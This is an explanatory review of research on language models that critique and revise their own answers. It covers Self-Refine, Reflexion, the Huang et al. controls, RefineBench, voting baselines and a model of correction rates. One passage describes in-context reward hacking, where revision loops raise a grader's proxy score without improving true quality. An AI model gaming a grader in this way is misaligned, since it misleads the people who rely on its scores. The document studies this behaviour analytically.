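# When language models revise their own answers without improving them

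## How a model critiques and revises its own answer

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting, one small piece at a time, how a given text, called the prompt, continues. In self-refinement, the model answers a question, is given its answer to criticise, and is then given the criticism and asked to write a better answer. This process can run once or many times. The model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, don't change, so any improvement has to come from the text added to the prompt.

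Similar loops are becoming more common. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites systems that modify code after running it, systems that replan after observing their environment, and systems that refine candidate programs using scores from an evaluator. All of these get new information in every round, while other systems use only the model's own comments. Much of the dispute over self-refinement is about this difference.

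### One pass through the loop

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a short transcript of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, answering a word problem. Christina is planning a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't turn up. She invited 16 friends, and bags cost $2 each. How much will she spend? The right answer is $24, for 16 × 0.75 = 12 bags. The model first answered $18. It subtracted the four absent friends, which left 12, and then discounted for the same absences again by multiplying by 0.75, which left 9 bags.

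The next prompt asked the model to critique its previous answer by reviewing it and finding problems. The model replied that it had made a mistake and recalculated the total as $24, for 16 × 3/4 = 12 bags at $2 each. The last prompt asked for an improved answer based on those problems, and the model gave $24.

The revision worked, even though the model's critique blamed the figure of 0.75 bags per invited guest, which the question supplies, and never mentioned the double discount. The wording of the request also implies that the answer has problems. In a companion transcript, Terry eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, and the model correctly calculated that 30 days would cost $75. Given the same request, it announced a mistake in much the same tone and halved the figure to $37.50. Someone who saw only the two critiques would struggle to tell which one to trust.

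The system must then decide which answer to give the user and whether to repeat the loop. In these transcripts, it returns the latest answer. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) sets out the alternatives. A system can keep every first answer, accept every revision, or apply a rule case by case. In some protocols, the model itself writes KEEP or CHANGE. A rule that uses only the first answer can avoid generating a revision, whereas a rule that compares both answers needs both to be generated.

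*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) compares the correction of a model's answer to medicine: the language model is the patient, a critic diagnoses the problem, and a refiner treats it. In self-refinement one model fills all three roles, but the critique and the revision can also come from outside the model that wrote the answer. The critique can be a number or a written comment. A number makes it easy to rank answers or decide when to stop revising, but it gives little information about what to fix.

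### Self-Refine and Reflexion

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models at OpenAI to criticise summaries. They distinguished conditional refinement, where the model rewrites an answer using a critique, from direct refinement, where it rewrites without one. Two papers from March 2023 then presented critique and rewriting as a loop that anyone could run on an existing model without further training.

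Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, wrote it down as an algorithm. It needs one model, three prompts and a stopping rule:

1. From the input x, the model writes a first output y₀.
2. The model writes feedback on its current output yₜ.
3. If the stopping rule fires, the loop returns yₜ. The rule can be a fixed number of rounds, or a signal in the feedback such as a score.
4. Otherwise the model writes yₜ₊₁ from x together with all the earlier outputs and feedback, and the loop goes back to step 2.

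The experiments allowed at most four rounds. The prompts contained worked examples of feedback that named a specific fault and remedy. For example, the feedback on a program that slowly adds up the numbers from 1 to N recommended the formula N(N+1)/2.

Across seven tasks, with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 as base models, the paper claimed an average improvement of about 20 percentage points, but the gains varied widely by task. With GPT-4, the score for writing a sentence that contains up to 30 given words rose from 15 to 45. For dialogue responses it rose from 25.4 to 74.6, but those two figures add up to 100 and look like the two shares of one preference vote, so the difference is not comparable to a gain on a fixed test. Scores on school mathematics problems barely changed. GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%, ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0%, and GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%.

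Madaan and colleagues explained the mathematics results by noting that ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, which left the loop with nothing to act on. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, GPT-3.5 gained 4.8 points. They also examined 35 failures in mathematics and code optimisation by hand. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%, while the rewriting step misapplied good feedback in only 6%. The sample is small, but most of its failures came from the critique.

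*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to agents, models that act over many steps in a game, a search tool or a programming environment. An "actor" attempts the task, an "evaluator" scores the attempt, and a "self-reflection" model uses the score and the record of the attempt to write advice. The agent then tries again, usually with the last one to three pieces of advice in its prompt. In one household simulation, the task was to examine a mug under a desk lamp. The agent picked up the mug, went to the wrong desk, and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, it wrote that the lamp was on desk 1, and on the second trial it went there and succeeded.

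Shinn and colleagues write that such feedback "acts as a 'semantic' gradient signal by providing the agent with a concrete direction". In ordinary training, a gradient specifies how each weight should change to improve a score. They propose that a sentence of advice can do the same job for a model whose weights don't change. This is a strong hypothesis, which later experiments tested. A gradient points towards a better score because of how it is computed, at least for small steps, but a sentence like "the lamp is on desk 1" helps because it is true, and a false one would send the agent to the wrong place. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee of success.

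The headline claims included a score of 91% on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems on which GPT-4 alone scored 80%. The other two were gains of 22 points on the household tasks over 12 trials and 20 points on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles. Each type of task used a different evaluator. For the household tasks, it was either a model's verdict or a hand-written rule that flagged repeated actions and attempts longer than 30 actions. For HotPotQA, the evaluator compared the agent's answer with the answer key. For programming, it ran tests that the model had written. On 50 hard Rust problems, GPT-4 solved 60% unaided, 68% with tests and reflection, and 52% with reflection but no tests.

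Later controlled tests cast doubt on much of the early gain from both methods, but the intuition behind them, that checking an answer is easier than producing one, is often right. It is the usual reply to Huang and colleagues, who ask why a model that can correct its answer doesn't simply give the right one first. Saunders and colleagues relied on a related idea, that confirming a bug someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. In one of their test tasks, finding true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a long logical formula can take a lot of search, while a single unsatisfied clause is enough to reject a proposed solution.

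The gift-bag problem has no such shortcut. The obvious way to check $18 is to redo the sum, and a model that misread the question once may misread it again. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, concluded that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them only in certain tasks. They give the example of naming politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately.

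### Where the feedback comes from

The survey by Kamoi and colleagues mainly covers work up to May 2024, so it predates most work on models trained to revise as they reason. Its distinctions are less dated than its coverage of the literature, and the most useful one concerns where the feedback comes from.

*Intrinsic self-correction* is self-refinement in which the model gets no outside information about whether its answer is correct. Huang and colleagues introduced the term, and *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses it the same way, to describe one model generating, critiquing and revising an answer without tools, answer keys or human comments. Both transcripts above show intrinsic self-correction, since the follow-up prompts would be the same whether the first answer was right or wrong.

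*External feedback* is information that the revising model did not produce, whether from a tool, a test, a person or another model. A calculator's result for 16 × 0.75 × 2 would count. Feedback can also be partly external. In Reflexion's programming experiments, the model chose the tests, but an interpreter ran them and supplied results that the model had not produced.

The value of external feedback depends on the checker. A *sound verifier* never accepts a wrong answer, though it may reject a right one. Examples in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) include a program that validates formal plans and a routine for the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. The routine simplifies the proposed expression and checks whether the result is 24. Tests that a model writes for itself can be far from sound. On MBPP, a second set of Python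 problems, Shinn and colleagues found that 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. GPT-4 scored 77.1% on MBPP with Reflexion and 80.1% without it.

An *oracle label* is the known right answer, used in an experiment to decide when to stop the loop. With one, the gift-bag loop would continue past $18 and stop at $24, and the yogurt loop would stop at $75, before a revision could make the answer wrong. The loop can correct wrong answers but never changes a right one, so accuracy can only rise or stay level. Even blind guessing would raise accuracy under that rule, given enough rounds. Kamoi and colleagues call such set-ups unrealistic, including Reflexion's HotPotQA experiment, because a user who already has the answer doesn't need the loop.

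The survey separates fair from unfair experiments, because even realistic ones can mislead. A fair test starts from the best first answer the model could have given with the instructions and tools available. If a system can use a search engine only while correcting, a gain may show only that search engines are useful. Similarly, in Self-Refine's 30-word task, the prompt for the first draft did not clearly say that every word had to appear, while the feedback prompt asked which words were missing, so an improvement could come from the clearer instruction.

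Kamoi and colleagues also distinguish between improving on the first answer and outperforming other uses of the same computing time. The standard comparison is *self-consistency*, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The model answers the same question several times independently, with some randomness in its choice of words, and the method returns the most common final answer. If five attempts at the gift-bag problem gave $24, $18, $24, $24 and $12, it would return $24. The method involves no critique. It relies on the assumption that correct lines of reasoning agree with one another more often than faulty ones do, and in its basic form it needs answers that a program can match and count. Since self-refinement also uses extra model calls, a gain over one unaided answer is weak evidence that the critique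 itself helped.

### What counts as an improvement

The *stated criterion* is what the prompt tells the model to improve, such as correctness or coverage of a list of words. The *true score* is the measure of success that the experimenters trust. In arithmetic, this is whether the answer matches the answer key. Jiang and colleagues use criteria such as an exact word count, and a program applies the same fixed rules to write the feedback and to judge the final text, so the feedback is always consistent with the true score.

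Essays are harder to score. The true score might be a panel of human ratings, which is too slow and expensive to collect at every round, so the loop uses a *proxy score* that it can compute immediately. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one model writes the essay and, under a different prompt, grades it. This grade is the proxy score. Human annotators grade the essays separately using the same instructions, which gives the true score.

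With both scores in view, it becomes possible to separate three outcomes that people tend to lump together as "self-refinement failed".

*The true score does not move.* This can happen because the loop leaves the answers alone. In a third transcript from Huang and colleagues, about flocks of sheep, the model apologised twice, rewrote its working twice, and kept the correct total of 260. It can also happen because repairs and breakages cancel out. Zhang does the accounting by sorting answers into four groups: right and still right, right then wrong, wrong then right, and wrong throughout. Only the middle two affect accuracy:

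change in accuracy = (wrong-to-right − right-to-wrong) / number of questions

If a revision loop corrects ten wrong answers out of a hundred and makes ten correct ones wrong, overall accuracy doesn't change, even though a fifth of the users get a different answer.

*The true score falls.* Breakages outnumber repairs, as they would if yogurt cases were more common than gift-bag cases. This can happen without a misleading score, since the gift-bag and yogurt loops compute no score.

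*The proxy score rises while the true score stalls or falls.* This is called *in-context reward hacking*, because the loop makes changes that raise the grader's score without serving the goal. "In-context" means that this happens through text in the prompt, without any training. An experimenter who records only the proxy score cannot tell this outcome from success. The risk was present from the start, when Madaan and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of human judges for some of their comparisons. They reported that its preferences agreed with human ones at 82% for reversing the sentiment of a review, 71% for dialogue and 68% for inventing acronyms. That may be enough agreement to compare two finished texts, but a loop that keeps revising towards the grader's preferences puts more weight on the cases where the grader and humans disagree.

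## Whether a second pass raises accuracy

When questions have an answer key, an experimenter can score a model's first answers, ask the model to review and revise them, and score them again, all without relying on a grader's taste. Huang and colleagues did this in 2023 for the best-known methods of the time and found that accuracy fell. In much of the later work, researchers either repeat this test on newer models or look for tasks where the result is different.

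### The 2023 experiments

The experiment used three question sets on which earlier papers had reported large gains: GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems), CommonSenseQA (1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and 100 questions from HotPotQA, which the models had to answer from memory. Most of the prompts also came from the earlier papers. Each model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For the last column, the experiment used the known correct answers, called oracle labels, to stop the loop as soon as the model was right.

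| Model and question set | First answer | One round | Two rounds | With oracle label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
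| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | – |
| Llama-2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |
| Llama-2 70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | – |

Without the label, accuracy falls in every row, but some of these falls are much stronger evidence than others. GPT-3.5 answered the full sets, but to save money the researchers gave the other models a random 200 questions from each of the two larger sets. GPT-4's fall from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K is therefore a net loss of 13 correct answers, which is hard to attribute to chance. GPT-4-Turbo's fall from 84% to 83% on CommonSenseQA is a net loss of only two, which is very little evidence of a real decline.

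GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA halved after one round of revision. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options in that set often have some connection with the question, so a model asked to reconsider can easily switch to one of them. The leading wording of the request may have made the drop worse. For GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, they used a neutral request, which said the answer could be correct or incorrect, and then tried two other wordings. No version raised accuracy on GSM8K, but the wording changed the size of the loss a great deal. After one round, Llama-2 scored 43.5%, 46.5% or 58.0%, depending on the wording, and GPT-4-Turbo scored 88%, 90% or 91%.

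### Three controls

The last column of the table reproduces the gains that earlier papers reported. It uses the same models and questions as the other columns, but the answer key decides when to stop revising. GPT-4 gains 2 points on GSM8K with the answer key and loses 6.5 without it. For GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, the two final scores differ by 48 points. Removing the answer key is the most important of the paper's three controls.

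Another control is to match the number of model calls. Huang and colleagues applied it to "multi-agent debate", in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debating for two rounds produced nine responses per question and scored 83.0% on GSM8K, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. Self-consistency, a majority vote over independent answers, scored 88.2% with nine responses and 82.5% with three, so debate with nine responses did about as well as voting with three. A likely reason is that copies that read one another's work stop making independent mistakes, and a vote depends on that independence.

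The voting result also weakens an explanation the paper gives for its main finding. Huang and colleagues suggest that a well-trained model's first response to a good prompt should already be the best it can do with that prompt, so adding a critique can only make the response worse. If that were quite right, repeated sampling wouldn't help either, but it added more than 11 points. The model could reach the right answer more often than its single attempts did, and asking it to review one attempt was a poor way to find that answer.

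The remaining control is the wording of the first prompt. Huang and colleagues added a sentence to the first prompt of Self-Refine's 30-word task, clearly telling the model to include every word. GPT-3.5 then covered 81.8% of the words in a single call, compared with the 67.0% that the Self-Refine paper had reported after seven calls. When Huang and colleagues ran the refinement loop on these drafts, coverage fell to 75.1%.

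*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* reaches a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. The paper allows that revision may help with style or safety, where a model may be better at judging its own output. Its experiments also used models that are now three years old. The three controls are still useful, though, because differences in which ones each study applied explain much of the apparent disagreement in later work.

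### Thirty-four newer models

Requests for revision are common. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that about 10% of 159,134 queries people had sent to ChatGPT asked for a refinement. Some of these users said what was wrong, while others just wanted a better answer. The researchers built a benchmark to compare the two situations and tested 34 models, including reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer and often seem to correct themselves along the way.

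The benchmark has 1,000 problems from 11 fields. About a third are mathematics, and others include law essays from the California bar exam, humanities essays from Korean universities, and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria. For most problems, language models drafted the checklist from a reference answer and the researchers edited it. Experts with doctorates reviewed a sample of 854 criteria and judged 96% of them appropriate. GPT-4.1 marks each answer against the checklist, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion.

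Each model gave a first answer and could revise it up to four times. With no feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, rising from 29.5% to 31.3%. GPT-5 rose from 27.5% to 29.1% and Claude Opus 4.1 from 18.7% to 20.8%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lost 0.1 points, and GPT-4.1 lost 1.6. The largest gain by any of the 34 models was 2.6 points.

These losses are smaller than those Huang and colleagues found, and the best proprietary reasoning models mostly made small gains. But GPT-4 started at 95.5% on GSM8K, so a second pass could spoil far more answers than it could correct. On RefineBench, at least seven in ten first answers failed, so a model that could find its own mistakes had many to fix.

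The effect of revision varied by field, which the averages don't show. In law, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, while changes in science and mathematics ranged from −1.2 to +2.5 points. Law problems make up only 14% of the benchmark, however, so 7.8 points is about 11 essays. GPT-5, by contrast, had better results in mathematics and statistics than in law. A model's gain also depended on the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4 improved noticeably on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, but gained only 0.8 points on RefineBench.

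### How much the feedback gives away

Lee and colleagues also ran the loop with guidance. After each turn, they gave the model the checklist criteria its answer had failed to meet. Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 81.7% after one revision and reached 98.4% by the fifth turn. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 98.2%. Smaller models benefited less. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.4% to 30.1%.

The feedback behind the 98.4% result was unusually generous. Most of the criteria come from a reference answer, and the judge scores the revision on the same criteria used for the feedback. The model is told which criteria its answer failed and can revise up to four times. The result therefore shows that the model can revise to meet a specification, but not how it would respond to ordinary feedback, such as "the second half is unconvincing".

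In one of two further experiments, models received the complete checklist when they revised but were not told which criteria they had missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 29.5% to 70.7% after one revision and to 75.8% by the end. Llama-3.1-70B's rose from 4.7% to 48.2%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models have some ability to refine their answers but struggle to work out what needs fixing.

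That may be right, but the experiment doesn't control for instructions. The model saw the checklist only after writing its first answer. If it had seen the checklist at the start, its first answers might have passed 70% of the time without revision. Testing this would require putting the checklist in the first prompt, as Huang and colleagues did with the list of words.

The other experiment gave the models half of the criteria. They met those but made much less progress on the rest. I think this kind of result is hard to explain by a lack of writing ability, because the same models could make the listed changes.

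The unlisted criteria still lagged behind when the researchers looked at criteria individually. This also answers a possible objection to the main result, that the pass mark is too strict to count partial repairs.

Newer models also make good use of informed feedback. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models feedback after each failed attempt and stopped when they succeeded. On 28 tasks that require reasoning in a specialised domain, no model solved more than about 14% with up to five independent attempts. With feedback, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 solved 50% within five. Both methods count a task as solved if any attempt passes, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But the feedback could draw on the right answer or the grading rubric, and critiques that used the rubric repaired far more of the failed requirements. The models also never had to revise an answer that had passed.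 The study therefore doesn't show whether these newer models have become better at revising unaided.

### Tasks where unaided revision helped

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (June 2026) provides the most favourable evidence for intrinsic self-correction. It uses tasks chosen because a second pass could plausibly help, such as those with a constraint to check or a long argument to retrace. The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after revision in four of the paper's seven tests.

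| Test | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| BBEH, open answers | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
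| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

BBEH, or BIG-Bench Extra Hard, is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The other three tests were the word games Wordle, Hangman and Codenames. Across all seven tests and five models, scores rose in 31 of 35 cases, and 19 of those increases were statistically significant. These results are very different from those of 2023.

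Boolean satisfiability, the task of making every clause of a logical formula true, produced the largest gains. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% after revision. If it had instead made two independent attempts at each formula, and a perfect checker had kept a correct one whenever there was one, it would have scored about 94% (1 − 0.244²), assuming all the formulas were equally hard. The same calculation gives 85% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which scored 82.9% after revision, and 57% for Mistral Large, which scored higher, at 65.0%.

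Real formulas differ in difficulty, so a fresh attempt would succeed on fewer of the failed formulas than this calculation implies. The models therefore did about as well as anyone could expect from a second attempt with reliable checking, and they did the checking themselves. In practice, though, a short program can check a solution with very little computation, so this is one of the tasks where users least need a model's own judgement.

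The prompts also differed. The first asked for an assignment that satisfies all clauses, while the review prompt told the model to check the clauses one by one and give a corrected assignment if it found an error. The authors checked that their review prompts added no new task information, and this one added nothing about the formula, but it did add a procedure for checking the answer. A first prompt that asked for the same check before answering would show how much of the gain depends on a separate revision.

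On the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, four of the five models started with accuracy between 9.5% and 16.5%. Blind guessing would do at least as well on questions with five or six options. When a model's first choices are worse than chance, even arbitrary changes tend to raise its score, so their gains after revising are weak evidence that these models found their mistakes.

### Which tasks benefit

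The researchers asked two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, to rate each of BBEH's 23 kinds of task for how much reasoning it needs and how easily someone can verify an answer. Tasks rated higher on either measure tended to gain more from revision. The rank correlation with the gain was 0.65 for ease of verification and 0.54 for reasoning, where 1 means that the two rankings match exactly. Accuracy on the first answer had almost no correlation with the gain, so the pattern doesn't merely reflect how hard the tasks were.

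Logic puzzles in which the solver deduces who owns what from a list of clues gained the most, an average of 16.2 points. Puzzles about who is lying gained 13.4, and arithmetic with times and dates gained 12.7. Film recommendations, which give the model no clues or sums to recheck, lost the most, at 4.3 points. Sarcasm detection lost 3.4 and sports questions lost 2.5.

However, the gains only loosely match ease of verification. The logic puzzles gained the most but scored only 36 out of 100 on that measure, while completing sequences of brackets scored 83, the highest, and gained only 3.1 points. The link with reasoning also has a simpler explanation than careful self-review, since long problems may benefit from any additional computation, including a fresh attempt.

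The clearest loss came in Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 98.7% of its clues when it revised them before sending, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. The authors suggest treating such a high rate of change as a warning sign, but the rate alone can't explain the loss, because Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues and its score rose from 1.198 to 1.289. Many clues can be acceptable in Codenames, so a model may have little evidence that its first one was good enough.

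Small score differences in the word games are weak evidence of whether revision helps. Mistral Large's Wordle score fell from 0.018 to 0.003 even though its revision step changed 0.0% of guesses, so the drop probably came from variation between runs.

### Weak first answers

Revision can look much better than it is when the first answers are poor. Zhang tested 29 open-weight models in 82 combinations of model and question set, and revision lowered accuracy in 39 of them. Losses were most common on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, where 20 of 28 models got worse. Accuracy also fell for 10 of 28 models on GSM8K and for 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations.

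Among the successes, Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K rose from 17.4% to 43.0% after revision. However, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) recorded 81.6% for the same model's first answers to a sample of the same problems. Zhang's procedures varied from one setting to another, and something about this one evidently lowered the initial score. Revision made up only part of the difference, leaving the model at about half the score its first answers received in the other study.

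CorrectBench, a benchmark by Tie and colleagues, compares 11 correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven sets. Self-Refine raised average accuracy across several models by 1.1 points on CommonSenseQA, 5.3 on GSM8K and 6.7 on MATH, a set of competition problems. But on GSM8K, asking for step-by-step working in a single call raised it by 5.5 points. The largest gain, 22.1 points, was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The average first score there was 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing on the usual four-option version.

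Results also varied widely among intrinsic methods. Reflexion without tools lost 18.8 points on GSM8K. RCI, the source of some of the prompts that Huang and colleagues used, gained 0.5 points on GSM8K and lost 3.7 on CommonSenseQA, close to what they would have predicted. Models with built-in reasoning generally gained little. CorrectBench has no majority-vote comparison, so majority voting might achieve even its solid gains with less computation.

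### The same budget spent on sampling

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* also compares revised answers only with single first answers, leaving sampling and self-consistency for future work.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) makes the missing comparison, between each method's accuracy and that of a majority vote that used the same number of tokens, or pieces of text. Mirzaei counted every token a method generated, including its critiques. The study tested three small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each on 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a subset of MATH. To measure the vote's accuracy at different token counts, Mirzaei generated 16 independent answers to each question and drew smaller groups from them.

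None of the seven methods was reliably better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten of them the method was reliably worse. With the largest model on MATH-500, three rounds of Self-Refine scored 66.7% and used about 2,600 tokens per question. A single answer scored the same with 543 tokens, and voting with Self-Refine's budget scored 73.0%.

In five of the six settings, Self-Refine's accuracy was identical to that of a single answer. The simplest explanation is that the loop left nearly all the first answers unchanged, or at least that its changes had no net effect. Self-Refine used about five times as many tokens as a single answer in these settings. With that many tokens, the vote got more answers right.

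Letting the model decide when to revise reduced computation but didn't make the loop useful. On the smallest model, the standard version of Reflexion never revised anything because the model judged all its answers correct, even though more than half of its MATH-500 answers were wrong. *ATLAS* (2026) reports that the critic in Self-Refine also often accepted the first draft, so on most questions the loop ended after one round of feedback. When Mirzaei forced Reflexion to continue, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 63.3% on MATH-500, which was below its single-answer score and 10 points below the vote.

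This work is careful but covers a narrow range of models. Small models may be especially poor critics, and all of the questions had short answers that a program could count. *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping for Large Language Models* (2026) tests a larger and newer model, deepseek-v4-flash, comparing three rounds of Self-Refine with a three-way vote that used about the same number of tokens. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, Self-Refine scored 71.2% and the vote 74.5%. On GSM8K, the scores were 97.0% and 96.8%, a difference of one question in 500. On MATH, they were 36.8% and 35.6%, a difference of six questions. The MATH scores are oddly low, given that every model in CorrectBench scored at least 66% on its sample, so something in the set-up may have limited both methods.

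Revision and voting can also work together. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), the model writes several solutions, critiques and refines each one, and then takes a vote. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on MATH-500 was 58.0%, compared with 29.6% for the strongest baseline, which used eight samples. But the authors acknowledge that they matched the number of samples, not the total computation. The baseline also looks weak beside Mirzaei's results, where an instruction-tuned model of the same family and size scored 44% with a single answer and 55.8% with a vote over 16.

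### Additional rounds

The experiments give little evidence that further rounds of revision add much accuracy. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) gave six small and mid-sized models up to five rounds on two question sets, in both open-ended and multiple-choice form. Accuracy rarely rose after the first or second round. Open-ended answers improved early and then levelled off or declined, while models changed their multiple-choice answers slowly and seldom corrected a wrong first choice. On RefineBench, models that revised for longer tended to score lower, although this may be because weaker models were slower to stop.

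Code efficiency improves more gradually with repeated revision. In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 and small models from Google and OpenAI refined their code for 50 programming tasks over ten rounds. All three produced more efficient code, but most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost kept rising steadily. Efficiency also differs from correctness because a working program can nearly always become somewhat faster, whereas revising a correct answer can only leave it correct or make it wrong.

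### Long proofs

Systems built around repeated checking have had their most impressive results in mathematical proof. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes one such system, which reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with models that were publicly available at the time, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). A later system, Aletheia, uses Google's Gemini Deep Think in separate roles as generator, verifier and reviser, and has moved from olympiad problems to research mathematics.

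These results show that language models can sometimes benefit from checking and revising their work. They are weaker evidence of how much the revision itself contributes, because each system changes several things at once and uses a great deal of computation. Another system, Nomos, achieved top results on the 2025 Putnam competition for university students by generating many solutions in parallel, scoring them and combining them, without using feedback to refine them.

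*Discover and Prove* (2026) isolates the effect better, by varying only the maximum number of self-verification rounds. The system found the right answer to 265 of 340 Putnam problems with no rounds, 292 with up to ten, and 293 with up to thirty. A problem counted as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeded, so running the system once would solve fewer. The additional rounds also used more computation, and the paper does not test whether using that computation for more attempts would have worked as well.

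Part of the benefit may come from having more room to work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) presents a model trained to check its own proofs. Its scores rose as the number of successive attempts increased from one to eight. On hard problems, the model could often detect that its proof was faulty but ran out of room to repair it, and a new attempt gave it that room. Extra room helps less on simpler problems. In Zhang's test of Phi-4-reasoning-plus on GSM8K, a length limit cut off 650 of the model's 1,319 first chains of working, yet it had four fewer right answers after a second pass.

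## The two rates that decide the outcome of repeated revision

The change in accuracy after a revision shows only the difference between how many wrong answers became right and how many right answers became wrong. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, illustrates this with a result from Huang and colleagues. GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 GSM8K problems correctly, and 183 after one round of review. The review could have corrected none of the nine wrong answers and spoiled 8 right ones, corrected all nine and spoiled 17, or done anything in between. When oracle labels kept the model from revising right answers, the total rose from 191 to 195, so the model must have corrected exactly four wrong answers.

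An experimenter can tell such cases apart only by scoring the same questions before and after revision and calculating two rates. The *correction rate*, c, is the share of wrong answers that one round of revision makes right, and the *introduction rate*, e, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Together with the starting accuracy, these rates determine the accuracy after one round and, if the rates stay constant, after every later round.

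### From one round to many

Let A be the share of answers that are right before a round. Of these, a share 1 − e stay right. Of the remaining 1 − A, a share c become right. So:

next accuracy = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)c

For a single round, this is simple arithmetic, and it is exact for the questions used to measure the rates. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, used it to compare 11 models, calling 1 − e the "confidence level" and c the "critique score". Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, then used it to forecast later rounds by assuming that c and e are the same in every round.

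Under that assumption, accuracy stops moving when a round spoils as many answers as it repairs, which means Ae = (1 − A)c. Solving for A gives the limit:

limit = c / (c + e)

Subtracting the limit from both sides of the first equation shows how fast accuracy gets there:

next accuracy − limit = (1 − c − e) × (A − limit)

Each round of revision multiplies the distance between a model's accuracy and its limit by 1 − c − e, the convergence factor, where c is the share of wrong answers the model corrects and e is the share of right answers it makes wrong. If c is 30% and e is 10%, the limit is 75% and the factor is 0.6. A model that starts at 50% accuracy rises to 60%, 66% and 69.6% over three rounds. One that starts at 95% has the same limit, so it falls to 87% and then to 82.2%.

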